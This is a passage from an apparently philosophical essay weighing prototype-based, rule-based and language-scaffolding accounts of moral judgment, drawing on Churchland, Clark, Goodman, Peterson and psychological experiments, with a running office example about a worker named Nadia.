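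Response times don't give Churchland's view much support either. In an experiment from *The Importance of Moral Construal*, people evaluated the same actions morally on some trials and for how useful or pleasant they were on others. The moral evaluations took 3.66 seconds on average and the others 3.82. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and both times are far longer than the few tenths of a second Churchland allows for reading an emotion in a face. The experimenters thought switching between kinds of question had slowed people down.

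Some psychologists draw the opposite conclusion from speed. In dual-process theories, quick judgments come from rules and slow ones from weighing outcomes. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bob, who leaves something he can't afford on the shop's shelf because he follows an intuitive rule against stealing. Churchland would say that Bob recognises taking it as theft, and either description fits a fast decision.

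Comparing quick with slow judgments also doesn't show whether people judge by rules or by likeness. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) reviews evidence that time pressure and mental load impair deeper moral reasoning but leave surface judgments intact. Those quick judgments could still use either rules or prototypes. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* summarises three experiments that fit the dual-process picture badly. People who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on intuition, however long they took, but they gave more weight to consequences in only one experiment.

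### How people sort wrongs

If moral categories have prototypes, people should treat some thefts and betrayals as better examples than others, as they do with fruit. But this finding wouldn't show that they judge acts by likeness to those examples. *Representations of moral violations* (2016) distinguishes how people represent the category of moral violations, including its members and their typical features, from how they decide that an act belongs to it. Rosch made a similar distinction about everyday categories. Someone may picture a typical theft as a masked man breaking a window, and still decide whether an act is theft by asking who owned the item and whether they agreed to its being taken. It is also unclear what "typical" should mean. A broken promise may be a much more typical wrong than a murder, and it is much less serious, so closeness to a typical wrong can't be all there is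 to wrongness.

Seriousness itself seems to be graded. For *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* (2017), researchers measured how severe people thought 20 violations were. A second group then saw all 190 possible pairs and decided which violation in each was worse. Their response times showed a distance effect. They chose faster when the violations differed more in severity, just as people pick the larger of two numbers faster when the numbers are far apart, like 2 and 9, than when they are close, like 8 and 9. The times also showed a semantic congruity effect, in which people are quicker to pick the larger of two large things than the smaller.

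These results make it unlikely that people simply label each act "wrong" or "not wrong". They fit a similarity space, where distances come in degrees. But an ordinary scale of seriousness, from trivial to terrible, would produce the same response times without any prototypes, and someone who stored rules could also store how serious it is to break each one.

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues propose a more specific prototype theory, called dyadic morality. They argue that people compare acts with a template in which one agent intentionally harms a vulnerable victim, and that the better an act fits, the more immoral it seems. In their view, even taboo acts with no obvious victim seem wrong because people perceive some harm in them.

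Rottman and Young (2019) tested whether people judge harmful and impure acts in the same way. In three studies with 426 adults, they varied the dose of a wrong, meaning how often someone did it or how much of it there was. They used the same words for both kinds of act, such as "occasionally" and "regularly", "small" and "large", or "millimeter" and "centimeter". Dose robustly affected how wrong people thought the harms were, but had considerably less effect on their judgments of the impure acts.

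If a single template of harm lay behind both kinds of judgment, increasing the amount of a bad thing should make both worse to a similar degree. The result counts against the template, although Gray could reply that people perceive harm in impurity without keeping track of its amount. It counts less against Churchland, who expects many prototypes and can give harm and impurity separate regions. A rule such as "never do this at all" could partly explain the weaker effect of dose, since a small violation breaks the rule as surely as a large one. But if people judged only by such a rule, dose would have no effect, and Rottman and Young did find some effect.

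Shirai and Watanabe (2024), in *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, looked for larger groupings. People read short episodes and rated how pleasant, arousing and moral each was, and how relevant it was to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A cluster analysis, which groups similar items, sorted the morally good episodes into three clusters and the bad ones into two. This offers some support for Churchland's idea that virtues and vices form groups, though his drawing of the space has six kinds of vice. The ratings were too coarse to separate lying from cheating. Like Rosch and Mervis's maps, the clusters only summarise what people report.

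McHugh and his colleagues doubt that stable prototypes exist. They compare moral categories with the category of things to pack in a suitcase, which people put together when they need it. They also cite a study in which people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading that someone used a basketball when a boat sank than after reading that a basketball was well worn, because the sinking had made floating relevant. By analogy, "lying" may bring different features to mind when someone covers for a friend than when a salesman hides a fault. On this view, a seemingly fixed category is a habit of sorting that has become automatic.

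The same theory explains how rules might seem to emerge. A child learns that hitting people is wrong and that kicking people is wrong, and groups them as hurting people. Later she adds hurting animals, and the group becomes inflicting harm. McHugh and his colleagues say that such a generalisation may look like a rule but isn't one, because the judgments still come from sorting cases into categories. But if she recognises a new act as inflicting harm and condemns it for that reason, her generalisation becomes hard to distinguish from a stored rule. The theory also lets categories shift with every situation, so it fits almost any pattern of judgments and is harder to test than a theory of fixed prototypes.

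### Rules that cut across kinds of wrong

The evidence that most favours unconscious rules comes from distinctions that people apply to very different acts. Suppose one shopkeeper takes £20 from a customer's open purse, while another sees a customer drop £20 by the till and says nothing until she has left. Both end up with the money, but the second gets it by an omission. Or suppose one factory owner poisons a river to drive out the people downstream, while another poisons it as a by-product of making paint.

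*Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (2012) tested whether people make these distinctions outside cases of violence, using violations that ranged from theft, cheating and littering to cannibalism and flag-burning. For every violation on which the researchers tested omissions, people judged an omission less wrong than an act and less deserving of punishment. The results for by-products were more mixed. When people rated how wrong each case was, they rated by-products less wrong than deliberate means for only about half of the violations, including theft and adultery but not cannibalism or group sex. When they had to choose which of two cases was worse, they judged the by-product less bad for every violation.

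People treat omissions the same way in littering and cannibalism, which have so little in common that likeness to familiar cases seems a poor explanation. A general rule such as "causing a wrong is worse than letting it happen" explains the pattern directly. The prototype theorist can reply that the typical case of almost any wrong is something a person does deliberately, so an omission would lie further from the centre of every category. This would also allow the effect to vary between categories, as it did when people rated by-products. But a defender of rules can attribute that variation to the rating scale, because the ratings of two acts can't differ much when both seem almost as bad as possible. On balance, the omission results favour a rule, or at least some abstract feature that people carry from one category to another.

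A person could learn such rules from examples, without anyone stating them. Suppose Nadia starts a new job and sees the office manager scold three colleagues for eating at their desks. One had curry, one had pizza and one had noodles. Nadia wonders whether the manager forbids all food at desks or only hot food. Suppose also that people bring in twenty kinds of food equally often, and five of them are hot. If all food were forbidden, the chance that the first three people caught would all have hot food is (5/20)³ = 1/64. If only hot food is forbidden, the chance is 1. So if Nadia first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now think the hot-food rule 64 times as likely as the other.

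Awad and his colleagues cite work by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon as evidence that rules partly drive moral judgment, and Nichols has argued that people learn moral rules by this kind of inference. The calculation weakens any argument that infers prototypes from the fact that people learn by example, since three examples were enough to support a rule. But it assumes that Nadia already had the two candidate rules in mind, and a full account would have to explain where she got them.

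Learning a rule and learning a prototype lead to different expectations about new cases. A baked potato is hot, but it hardly smells and looks nothing like curry. If Nadia has learned the rule about hot food, she should expect a scolding for the potato as confidently as for a second curry. If she judges by likeness to the three meals, she should be less sure about the potato, and she might expect a scolding for a cold but pungent tuna salad. An experimenter can test between the two accounts by checking whether people's confidence stays level until a sharp boundary or declines gradually as cases become less like the familiar ones.

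### Jumping the queue

Awad and his colleagues studied the familiar rule that people in a queue wait their turn. They recruited 407 people online and kept the data from the 301 who passed attention checks. Each participant read either 12 short stories about a deli, 7 about a queue for a bathroom, or 6 about airport security. In one of the deli stories, a customer who is already eating soup drops his spoon and needs another. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to cut the line. They also estimated how long the person cutting would delay the others, how much that person would gain and the others would lose, and what would happen if people could always cut for that reason.

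The researchers start from an intuition that a simple rule against cutting in line can't explain. It is usually fine to go to the front for a glass of tap water but not for a soda, even if both take equally long to serve. They propose that people apply the rule when thinking quickly and work out when to override it when thinking more slowly, either by comparing outcomes or by asking what everyone could agree to. One way to do the latter is to imagine that everyone felt free to go to the front for the same reason. Suppose each drink takes 10 seconds and, of fifty lunchtime customers, two want tap water and thirty want a soda. If everyone who wanted tap water went to the front, the total delay would be 20 seconds. If everyone who wanted a soda did so, it would be 300 seconds, and most people in the queue would be trying to get to the front.

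A prototype theorist would give a different explanation. Asking for tap water or a new spoon resembles the small favours that staff do between orders, while buying a soda resembles buying lunch. This explanation works well for cases people have met before. Awad and his colleagues point out that a system trained on examples will go wrong when a justified exception differs dramatically from everything in its training, whereas a person can judge such an exception by imagining everyone doing the same. They also point out that a system with fixed rules fails when its rules are too general for an unusual case, so their criticism applies equally to stored rules.

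The queue stories can't show which account is right. Even if participants' verdicts closely followed their estimates of delay and benefit, those estimates could be the conditions of a rule, the inputs to a calculation, or the dimensions of a similarity space. The researchers model the judgments with conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. Such statements could be rules that people store or rules that only describe their judgments.

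### Evidence from the brain

Churchland (1998) supports his account with two patients whose moral failures followed damage to particular brain areas. One of them, Boswell, a patient of the neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio, had a form of encephalitis that damaged both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus and areas that help people recognise faces. He couldn't remember anything for longer than about forty seconds. He also couldn't "see evil" in pictures of emotionally charged and potentially violent scenes. He missed the negative emotions in people's faces and made up innocent explanations for the scenes.

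Churchland reasonably describes this as a failure of moral perception. But Boswell's inability to recognize anger and fear would also have hampered someone who judged by rules. To apply "don't threaten people" to a picture, a person has to notice that someone in it is threatening someone else. The case shows that moral judgment needs perception, which both accounts can accept.

EVR was a respected accountant, a devoted father and a faithful husband until his forties, when surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobes. The operation damaged the lower middle part of the lobes, called the ventromedial frontal cortex, and its connections to the amygdala, which seems to be involved in fear and anxiety. His IQ was still 140, but within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility and made ruinous financial decisions, and his wife had divorced him. He then briefly married a prostitute.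 Churchland, following the Damasios, thinks that EVR could still reason about what to do but no longer had the bodily feelings that normally steer people away from bad choices.

EVR's case counts against the idea that intelligence and the right principles are enough for good conduct, but it doesn't show that his moral prototypes were missing. Churchland's references include a 1991 paper by Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio about a patient with ventromedial damage and "acquired sociopathy" who, according to the title, had "preserved access and processing of social knowledge". Such a patient appears to know how people ought to behave but to lack whatever turns that knowledge into action. On Churchland's theory, the connections from the space of social situations to the space of behaviour would have failed, whereas on a rule theory the patient would still have the rules but no longer be moved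 by them.

Brain imaging of healthy people has mostly shown where activity occurs. When his 1998 essay was reprinted in 2010, Paul Churchland wrote that imaging had fulfilled his hopes "beyond even my own fond expectations" by revealing a number of relevant locations in the brain. *The neural mechanisms of moral cognition*, a 2003 review by William Casebeer and Patricia Churchland, concluded that the more realistic the moral task, the more widespread the brain areas it involved. Casebeer's *Moral cognition and its neural constituents* (2003) tentatively inferred that the psychology behind virtue theory was the most neurobiologically plausible, which fits Paul Churchland's Aristotelian view of character. But widespread activity is weak evidence for prototypes, because a person who applied rules to a realistic scene would also have to see faces, follow a story, and work out what people wanted.

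Neuroscientists can test Churchland's proposal more directly by recording people's brain activity while they read about different wrongs, and checking whether two thefts produce more similar patterns than a theft and an assault do. If so, the brain groups wrongs by kind in at least one area, as he predicts. But anyone who applies the rule "don't steal" also has to recognise thefts, so her brain may well group them too. A more revealing experiment would test whether people judge a theft more slowly or less confidently the further its pattern is from the average pattern for theft, using only cases that meet the definition of theft equally clearly. A prototype account predicts that they would, whereas a simple rule account predicts no such effect.

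### Which findings favour which account

The cases of Aunt Betty and the congressman, and the findings on dumbfounded subjects, are evidence against the view that decent people are guided by a code they can recite. Few psychologists defend that view, though Churchland has reason to think it is common elsewhere. The distance effect for severity and the strong effect of dose on judgements of harmful acts mildly favour a graded account, such as a similarity space. The omission effect favours abstract rules because it appeared across many kinds of wrong, and the weak effect of dose on judgements of impure acts slightly favours them too. The response times, clusters of ratings and findings from the two patients fit both accounts about equally well.

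The question may be hard to answer partly because "moral judgment" covers several things. Malle (2021) distinguishes four kinds: evaluations of something as good or bad, judgments about norms, judgments of wrongness, and blame. Nadia's wince at the manager's joke is an evaluation, and the joke's likeness to earlier humiliations may be enough to explain it. If a new colleague asks whether he may imitate a client's accent at the office party, she has to judge what a norm allows, and a rule is a natural form for her answer. Blaming the manager may depend on whether he knew that Tom was in the room. She may use prototypes for the evaluation, something like a rule for the norm judgment, and inference about other people's minds for blame.

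## What do moral rules and words add, if knowledge is not made of them?

Nadia often argues with colleagues about right and wrong, gives reasons, repeats rules to newcomers and asks people what they meant. If her moral knowledge lies in the connections of her brain and not in sentences, it is not obvious what this talk is for. Churchland originally answered that people argue about morals mainly to get one another to see a case differently. Clark thought that words do much more than this, and the two debated the question in print in 2000.

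### Arguing about likeness

Churchland (2007), in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, thinks that people who argue about morals take turns drawing attention to features of the case and to its likeness to prototypes they both have, rather than deducing conclusions from shared premises. Each hopes to move the pattern in the other's brain from one region of activation space to another. In his example of abortion, one person calls the fetus a mindless clutch of cells and concludes that the woman has no duty to preserve it. The other calls it a miniature person and concludes that she does. Both know what a cluster of cells is and what a person is, but they disagree about which of the two a fetus resembles.

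A lot of real argument is like this. Holding up an ultrasound picture doesn't supply a step in a proof, and neither does pointing out that an early embryo is smaller than a grain of rice. Churchland can also explain why the picture often has no effect, since a pattern deep inside one region must change a lot to leave it.

But people can agree about what a fetus is like and still disagree about what the pregnant woman owes it. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that the fetus is a person. She imagined a woman who wakes to find that strangers have connected a violinist to her kidneys, and that he will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Thomson thought the woman would be morally allowed to disconnect him. Her argument relies on similarity between cases, as Churchland would expect, but nobody has a learned prototype for the violinist's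 situation. People have to construct the case from what they know about kidnapping, illness and rescue.

Demands for consistency are harder for him to explain. In the similarity space from the earlier example, Nadia's comforting lie to Tom counted narrowly as a kindness, and a slightly less protective lie counted as a lie for gain. Suppose a colleague, Sam, tells a lie of the second sort to a nervous intern, and Nadia calls him a liar. Sam objects that she did the same for Tom. His complaint is that she gave two different verdicts without a difference that justifies them. He would be equally satisfied if she excused him or condemned herself, so he isn't pushing her towards either prototype. The network does contain a difference between the two lies, since they fall on opposite sides of a border. But it classifies one case at a time, so nothing in it detects a problem with the two verdicts.

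People who regard the fetus as a person but would allow abortion after rape face the same demand, because the father's crime doesn't make the fetus any less like a person. Churchland could reply that people have a prototype for double standards too, and that Sam is trying to activate it. But to see that she has applied a double standard, Nadia has to keep both verdicts in mind and compare them, and Churchland's account of argument includes no way to do that.

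He also sets aside arguments between people who don't share prototypes, and refers instead to moral progress, the slow change over generations in the prototypes that a society teaches its children. This doesn't explain what two such people can do for each other in a single conversation.

### Words as tools

Clark (2000), in *Word and Action*, accepts the connectionist picture of individual skill and objects only to Churchland's inference about language, that the rules we can state are a "pale and partial reflection" of moral character. He compares this to calling the rake and the plough pale reflections of our real ability to farm. A plough lets the farmer use her skill on ground she could not work by hand, but it doesn't copy that skill. Clark adds that even Kant, the philosopher most closely associated with universal moral laws, thought that no further rule governs how to apply a law to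 a particular situation, and that people may need examples to learn how.

Clark had first defended the importance of moral talk in "Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving" (1996), which focused on how people solve moral problems together. In many of the most important cases, people with different needs have to find a course of action they can all accept as fair. They start by stating, often crudely, what each of them wants, then exchange proposals until they reach something acceptable. Clark's examples are the debates about euthanasia and about legal limits on what people do online.

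Nadia's office could go through the same process. Tom doesn't mind teasing from friends but dreads it in front of clients. The manager wants relaxed meetings. A new colleague wants to know in advance what is allowed. They settle on "No jokes about how anyone speaks when clients are present." The sentence leaves out most of what each of them understands about humiliation, and their prototypes may still differ, but it gives them a shared rule. Anyone can propose an exception to it or check whether the manager has kept to it.

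Clark's later paper adds that words help people notice moral patterns. He argues that learning systems tend to find only fairly superficial regularities unless they have some relevant knowledge built in. A label can make a hidden regularity obvious. In poker, 9-10-J-Q-K and 10-J-Q-K-A are different sets of cards, but once a player calls each of them a "straight", they have something simple in common. He thinks words such as "promise", "right" and "duty" make patterns in social life easier to see in the same way. Feeding a neighbour's cat and repaying a loan look nothing alike, but a child can group them more easily if she hears people call both keeping a promise.

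His evidence comes from an experiment in which the psychologist Roger Thompson and his colleagues trained chimpanzees to associate one plastic token with pairs of matching objects, such as two shoes, and another with pairs that didn't match, such as a shoe and a cup. The trained chimps could judge whether two pairs showed the same relation. Two cups and two shoes do, because both pairs match. A cup with a shoe and a ball with a banana also do, because neither pair matches. Clark reports that chimps without the token training could not learn the task.

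Tokens might help because looking at only some of the objects gives a chimp no partial clues to learn from. Suppose every object is either a shoe or a cup. Two pairs can then be displayed in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, and in 8 of them the two pairs show the same relation. A chimp that looked at any three of the four objects would still have only an even chance of answering correctly. If it instead recalls a token for each pair, it has only two things to compare, and the answer is "same" whenever the tokens match. Clark conjectures that the chimps do this.

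The experiment supports the general claim that labels make some relations easier to learn. It supports the claim about morality less strongly, because sameness is much more clearly defined than greed or betrayal, and because failure after limited training doesn't show that a pattern can't be learned without labels. The tokens also name relations rather than state rules. And a label can help only someone who learns when to apply it. When a mother tells her son that keeping the extra sweets was greedy, she is giving him one more correction of the kind that Churchland's account of learning already includes. Churchland can therefore accept that labels matter for learning without changing his view of what the child acquires.

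Clark takes his remaining point, about adult thought, from the linguist Ray Jackendoff. When someone puts a thought into words, she can hold it steady, keep it apart from other thoughts and come back to it later from another angle. This fills a gap in Churchland's account of argument. Once Nadia has said "My lie to Tom was kind" and "Sam's lie to the intern was not", she can compare the two verdicts and look for a difference between them. People can also use words to question themselves before they act. Clark's examples include asking how we would feel if someone else did what we are about to do, and whether a choice shows courage or greed.

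The philosopher Bruce Hunter, an editor of the volume in which the paper appeared, objected that labels may help people learn, and talk may help them evaluate what others do, but it doesn't follow that anyone adopts a rule and acts on it. Clark replies that evaluating others isn't sharply separate from deciding how to act, because people evaluate their own choices by the same criteria and adjust their conduct accordingly. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that words influence action through reflection, not that people follow rules.

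### The Dreyfus brothers on expertise

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave rules a smaller place than Clark did. Their general model of how adults acquire skills has five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent performer, proficient performer and expert. A novice driver follows instructions, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience she notices things nobody listed, such as the sound of the engine, and an expert simply does what the situation calls for. In 1990 they applied this model to ethics. A child might start with "Never lie" and become an adult who responds well to each situation without consulting anything.

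In their model, the Dreyfus brothers treat reasoning from universal principles as a regression to a stage before expertise. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had called such reasoning post-conventional and ranked it as the highest stage of moral development.

Clark agrees with them that maxims can't replace an expert's trained responses, in ethics or in chess. He disagrees that maxims are useful only to beginners, partly because labels and maxims help make moral patterns learnable. The case for collaboration also shows how ethics differs from chess. A grandmaster owes her opponent no explanation of a move, but a manager who has to choose which of two employees to lay off owes them an explanation that goes beyond her instincts and experience, however good those are. If moral competence includes being able to justify a decision to the people it affects, an expert who lost that ability would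 be worse at ethics.

The brothers' model does describe something real about fluency. A person who has to remind herself not to mock a stammer has more to learn than someone who would never think of doing it. But the fluent person may still need words when a friend asks her why the mockery was wrong, or when two of her own responses conflict.

### What Churchland conceded

Campbell and Hunter's *Moral Epistemology Naturalized* (2000) includes Clark's paper, a reply from Churchland, and a short answer from Clark. In the reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition*, Churchland first concedes that human moral thinking depends on an interplay between the brain and an external "scaffolding" of language and institutions, and that an account of brain mechanisms alone will be "missing something vital". He adds that the same is true of science.

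Churchland compares moral rules with the pencil marks people make when they add long columns of figures. The marks help a brain do sums it would otherwise find hard, but they stay on the paper. He accepts that rules are useful but still denies that a person's moral knowledge consists of rules she has internalised. He thinks people usually turn to rules, arguments and courts only when something has gone wrong. Even then, someone has to recognise that a rule applies, which he thinks depends on trained perception.

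He is probably wrong that people turn to rules mainly after trouble starts. Flatmates often draw up a cleaning rota on the day they move in, and parents tell children not to hit the new baby before the baby arrives. Here people use words to settle what they will expect of one another before anyone has the relevant experience.

Churchland then argues that rules matter even more than Clark had claimed, because they let a society accumulate moral learning over many lifetimes. He contrasts the laws in Exodus, which demanded death for anyone who cursed a parent and allowed owners to beat slaves as long as the slaves survived, with the laws of a modern country. Modern regulation has also made new activities possible, such as banking and labour law practice. He admits that the average North American today probably has little better moral character than someone in the ancient Levant did, and that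 most of the progress lies in institutions.

This admission has a consequence that he doesn't discuss. If most moral progress lies in statutes, precedents and court procedures, which consist largely of sentences, then much of what humanity has learned about how to live together is not in the tuned connections of anyone's brain. Churchland can still say that an individual's character is a matter of skill, but his theory of prototypes then describes only that skill, and not the moral knowledge held in laws and procedures.

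Clark (2000), in *Making Moral Space*, compared himself and Churchland to two nations divided by a common language. They shared the connectionist view of the brain, and Clark found it hard to say exactly what separated them. He thought the difference concerned the role of moral talk and what morality is, and therefore what moral progress is.

In discussing moral talk, Clark and Churchland disagreed about how far language sets humans apart from other animals. Clark argued that all abstract thought depends on words and other symbols. In reply, Churchland explicitly denied that language was the dividing line. He attributed the difference between human and animal intelligence to people's ability to anticipate events further ahead and act on what they anticipate. Clark (2005), in *Word, Niche and Super-Niche*, went on to say that language marks "a genuine discontinuity in the space of animal minds".

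They also disagreed about how words work in the brain. Churchland had written in 1996 that the brain does not distinguish practical from theoretical knowledge, because it stores both in the strengths of its connections. Clark thought that a sentence affects thinking without first becoming part of that knowledge. In *Material Symbols* (2006), he rejected both the idea that people translate words into an inner code with the same content and the idea that they think in a language such as English. He had argued since the 1990s that words instead complement the brain's pattern recognition. In his 2000 paper, he explained that words give the brain new objects to work on, as written numerals do in arithmetic.

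The dispute about progress depended on whether there is a social world for moral knowledge to get right. Churchland thought that people learn to navigate society much as scientists learn about nature, so both kinds of knowledge can steadily improve. Clark replied that moral vocabulary partly creates the society people have to navigate, just as traders invented options and futures contracts and then traded them. Societies with different vocabularies could therefore develop in different directions, with no single best outcome. Churchland agreed that people partly construct the social world but thought they could still make progress by learning from what they have built.

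A new name can change which arguments seem natural. Clark's example is the phrase "right to die", which people had begun to use for the right to refuse life-prolonging treatment, considered by the US Supreme Court in Nancy Cruzan's case in 1990. Following the philosopher Carl Wellman, Clark notes that if courts adopted the label, it would invite the argument that patients also have a right to a doctor's help in ending their lives. Opponents of assisted suicide would say that the label hides the difference between stopping a treatment and giving a lethal drug. If they are right, the label is misleading, which is possible only if the two acts differ whatever people call them. Clark can accept this, since he allows that human flourishing limits which moral frameworks will work, though he thinks it leaves a great many possibilities open.

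### A new rule at nine o'clock

A simple case tests all three accounts. For years, people in Nadia's office have given clients' phone numbers to colleagues in other departments, and she has always thought this was helpful. On Monday morning, the director announces that nobody may pass on a client's number without asking the client first. That afternoon, Nadia hears Sam read out a client's number to someone in sales, and she thinks he has done something wrong. The Friday before, she would have thought he was being helpful.

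Slow training can't explain the change. If each corrected example closed 5% of the gap between her old verdict and the new one, 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% of the gap would remain after 14 examples, and by three o'clock she has had none. A far higher learning rate would let single incidents overturn what she has learned over many years. The recurrent connections that Churchland uses to explain context don't solve the problem by themselves either. A trace that keeps 80% of its strength at each step has about 1% left after 20 steps, which would take a brain well under a minute. Something has to preserve the announcement for six hours and apply it when Sam speaks.

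Churchland's best reply is that the announcement made Nadia see an old practice as a case of something she already understood, such as betraying a confidence. A single sentence could do this because she already had the prototype she needed. This is plausible for phone numbers but less so for an arbitrary rule. If the director had announced that only staff whose surnames began with A to M could pass on numbers on Mondays, Nadia could have applied that rule the same afternoon, though it resembles nothing she knows. Churchland could call the rule scaffolding if she had to read it from a notice on the wall, but less easily if she had stored it in her memory.

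The Dreyfus brothers would say that the announcement made Nadia a novice again in one small area. That fits her first day, when she has to stop and think, and it predicts that after a few months she will ask clients for permission without thinking about the rule. It also explains why she might give out a number herself at four o'clock, when she is in a hurry and her old habit takes over. But it is odd to call her condition on Monday afternoon a regression, because a colleague who ignored the announcement and relied on years of expertise would act worse than she does.

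Clark's account fits this case best. The sentence directs Nadia's attention to a feature she used to ignore, whether the client agreed, and gives everyone in the office the same standard on the same day. She still needs her trained perception to recognise what counts as asking and what counts as passing a number on. But the case also goes beyond what Clark argued for. It answers Hunter's objection by showing that someone can adopt a rule in the morning and judge by it in the afternoon, which means accepting that an experienced adult can store a rule.

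A rule's effect may depend on what is taught with it. Malle distinguishes judging what a norm allows from evaluating something as bad. Nadia would probably think that Sam had broken the surname rule without feeling that he had done anything bad. But if the director explains the phone-number rule by describing a client whose violent former husband got her new number from the office, Nadia may wince when Sam reads out a number. She would have learned from one vivid case, which an exemplar account allows but a slowly averaged prototype does not.

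An experimenter could separate these effects by giving one group only the rule and another only the story, then asking both about a colleague who passes on a client's home address. Most people given only the rule would probably allow this, because the rule covers only phone numbers. People given only the story would probably condemn it almost as strongly as passing on a phone number, and would be more lenient when the information was less useful for finding the client.

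## What makes two moral cases similar, and can two minds share the measure?

Someone who disapproves when Sam reads out a client's phone number will probably also disapprove when he reads out a client's home address, because the acts are alike. Prototype theories rely on this kind of likeness throughout. But a phone number is also like a winning lottery number, since both are strings of digits, and reading out a lottery number harms nobody.

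The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this sort of trouble made similarity almost useless as an explanation. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of an essay from the early 1970s, he argues that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar is uninformative until someone specifies the respect. Counting shared properties doesn't help if every class a thing belongs to counts as one of its properties. In a world of just three jokes, the manager's mimicry of Tom, the sister's teasing and the friend's joke about parking, the first two share two classes: the one containing only them and the one containing all three. Every other pair also shares exactly two. In a world of *n* things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so by this count everything is equally similar to everything else.

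Goodman argues that we cannot settle similarity by counting only important properties, because importance changes with the person and the purpose. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about weight and each owner cares about destination. Two glasses of colourless liquid look more alike than either does to a glass of red liquid. But if one colourless liquid is water, the other is hydrochloric acid and the red one is water with vegetable dye, a thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together.

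He adds that once we specify the respect in which two things are similar, we no longer need to mention similarity. If two jokes are similar in that both humiliate someone, we can just say that both humiliate someone. A prototype theorist argues in a circle if she explains Nadia's verdict by the joke's similarity to other cruel jokes and then explains that similarity by their all being cruel.

### Weighting the axes

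Nadia's comforting lie to Tom shows how much depends on the choice of respects. Her answer sat at (0.8, 0.7) on axes for deception and protection, slightly nearer to "tactful kindness" at (0.3, 0.9) than to "lie for gain" at (0.9, 0.1). That calculation counted a difference in deception exactly as much as an equal difference in protection. A more general formula gives each axis a weight, *w*:

distance = √(*w*₁ × (difference in deception)² + *w*₂ × (difference in protection)²)

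If *w*₁ is 2 and *w*₂ is 1, the distances are:

- from "lie for gain", √(2 × 0.1² + 0.6²) = √0.38 ≈ 0.62
- from "tactful kindness", √(2 × 0.5² + 0.2²) = √0.54 ≈ 0.73

Nadia's answer now counts as a lie for gain, although neither the facts nor the prototypes have changed. With *w*₂ at 1, the classification changes when *w*₁ exceeds 4/3.

The choice of axes matters just as much. The example has a prototype called "lie for gain" but no axis for how much the speaker gains. If we add one on which a lie for gain scores 0.9 and both tactful kindness and Nadia's answer score 0.1, her answer is 1.01 from "lie for gain" and still 0.73 from "tactful kindness", even with the double weight on deception. It therefore counts as a kindness again. By choosing axes and weights, we could get almost any verdict we liked.

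On Churchland's account, nobody chooses the respects in which two moral cases count as similar. Training stretches a network's activation space in some directions and squeezes it in others until the network gives the right answers. Each trained network therefore has a definite measure of similarity. Goodman had suggested that explanation might run in this direction, with things becoming alike because people apply the same word to them.

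This avoids the circularity, since similarities learned in training can explain how a person judges a new case. But if the verdicts in training determined which cases count as similar, their similarity is not evidence that those verdicts were correct. A child whose parents praised every lie that brought in money would learn a space in which swindles were close to acts of thrift.

### Principles as regions

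The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a general theory of such spaces in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He treats a concept as a region in a space whose axes are qualities that vary by degree. Colours, for example, vary in hue, intensity and lightness, and light blue is closer to ice blue than to mahogany red. Like Churchland, he thinks children learn concepts from a few prototypes.

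Gärdenfors can accept much of what Goodman says, because in Gärdenfors's theory the relevant axes and their weights vary with context. This may also explain why people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, as the psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1977. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, but the order of the question may change which qualities people attend to.

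If every point in a space belongs to its nearest prototype, the space divides into regions with straight borders, called Voronoi regions. In Nadia's space, the border runs where protection equals 0.75 × deception + 0.05. For a lie as deceptive as her answer to Tom, that is the protection score of 0.65 found earlier. Doubling the weight on deception moves the border to 1.5 × deception − 0.4, so a lie that deceptive needs a protection score above 0.8 to count as a kindness.

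The philosopher Martin Peterson applied this geometry to ethics in *The Ethics of Technology* (2017). His regions represent five principles for judging technologies: cost-benefit analysis, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each principle has at least one prototype, a case to which it clearly applies. To judge a new case, a person finds the most similar prototype and applies its principle. Peterson starts from Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike, and he keeps principles, which Churchland wants to do without.

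Peterson tested the idea by asking people to compare cases and choose a principle for each. As a group, they tended to choose the same principle for cases they rated as morally similar, and for some prototypes as many as 90% agreed. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science, objected in 2017 that one person might compare two cases by how catastrophic their consequences were and another by how fair they were. Averaging their ratings would then make no sense, because the ratings would measure different things.

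Verheyen and Peterson ran a larger study to answer her. They wrote ten engineering cases, two for each principle, with little in common on the surface between the two. For autonomy, they used internet censorship in China and a Texas town's attempt to govern fracking. They recruited 475 students from a compulsory engineering ethics course, and 392 passed the checks on attention and effort. Each student rated how similar all 45 pairs of cases were "from a moral point of view", on a scale from 1 to 7, and picked a principle for each case. One group picked principles first and the other rated similarity first.

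A scaling program then mapped the cases from the average ratings, as in Rosch and Mervis's study. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle were close together in both groups, including the group that had not yet seen the principles. In two dimensions, the cases for autonomy and fairness overlapped. For every case, the principle chosen most often was the one the researchers had intended. More than 80% chose precaution for the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after engineers had warned against the launch, but only about half chose cost-benefit analysis for a case about the cost of carbon emissions.

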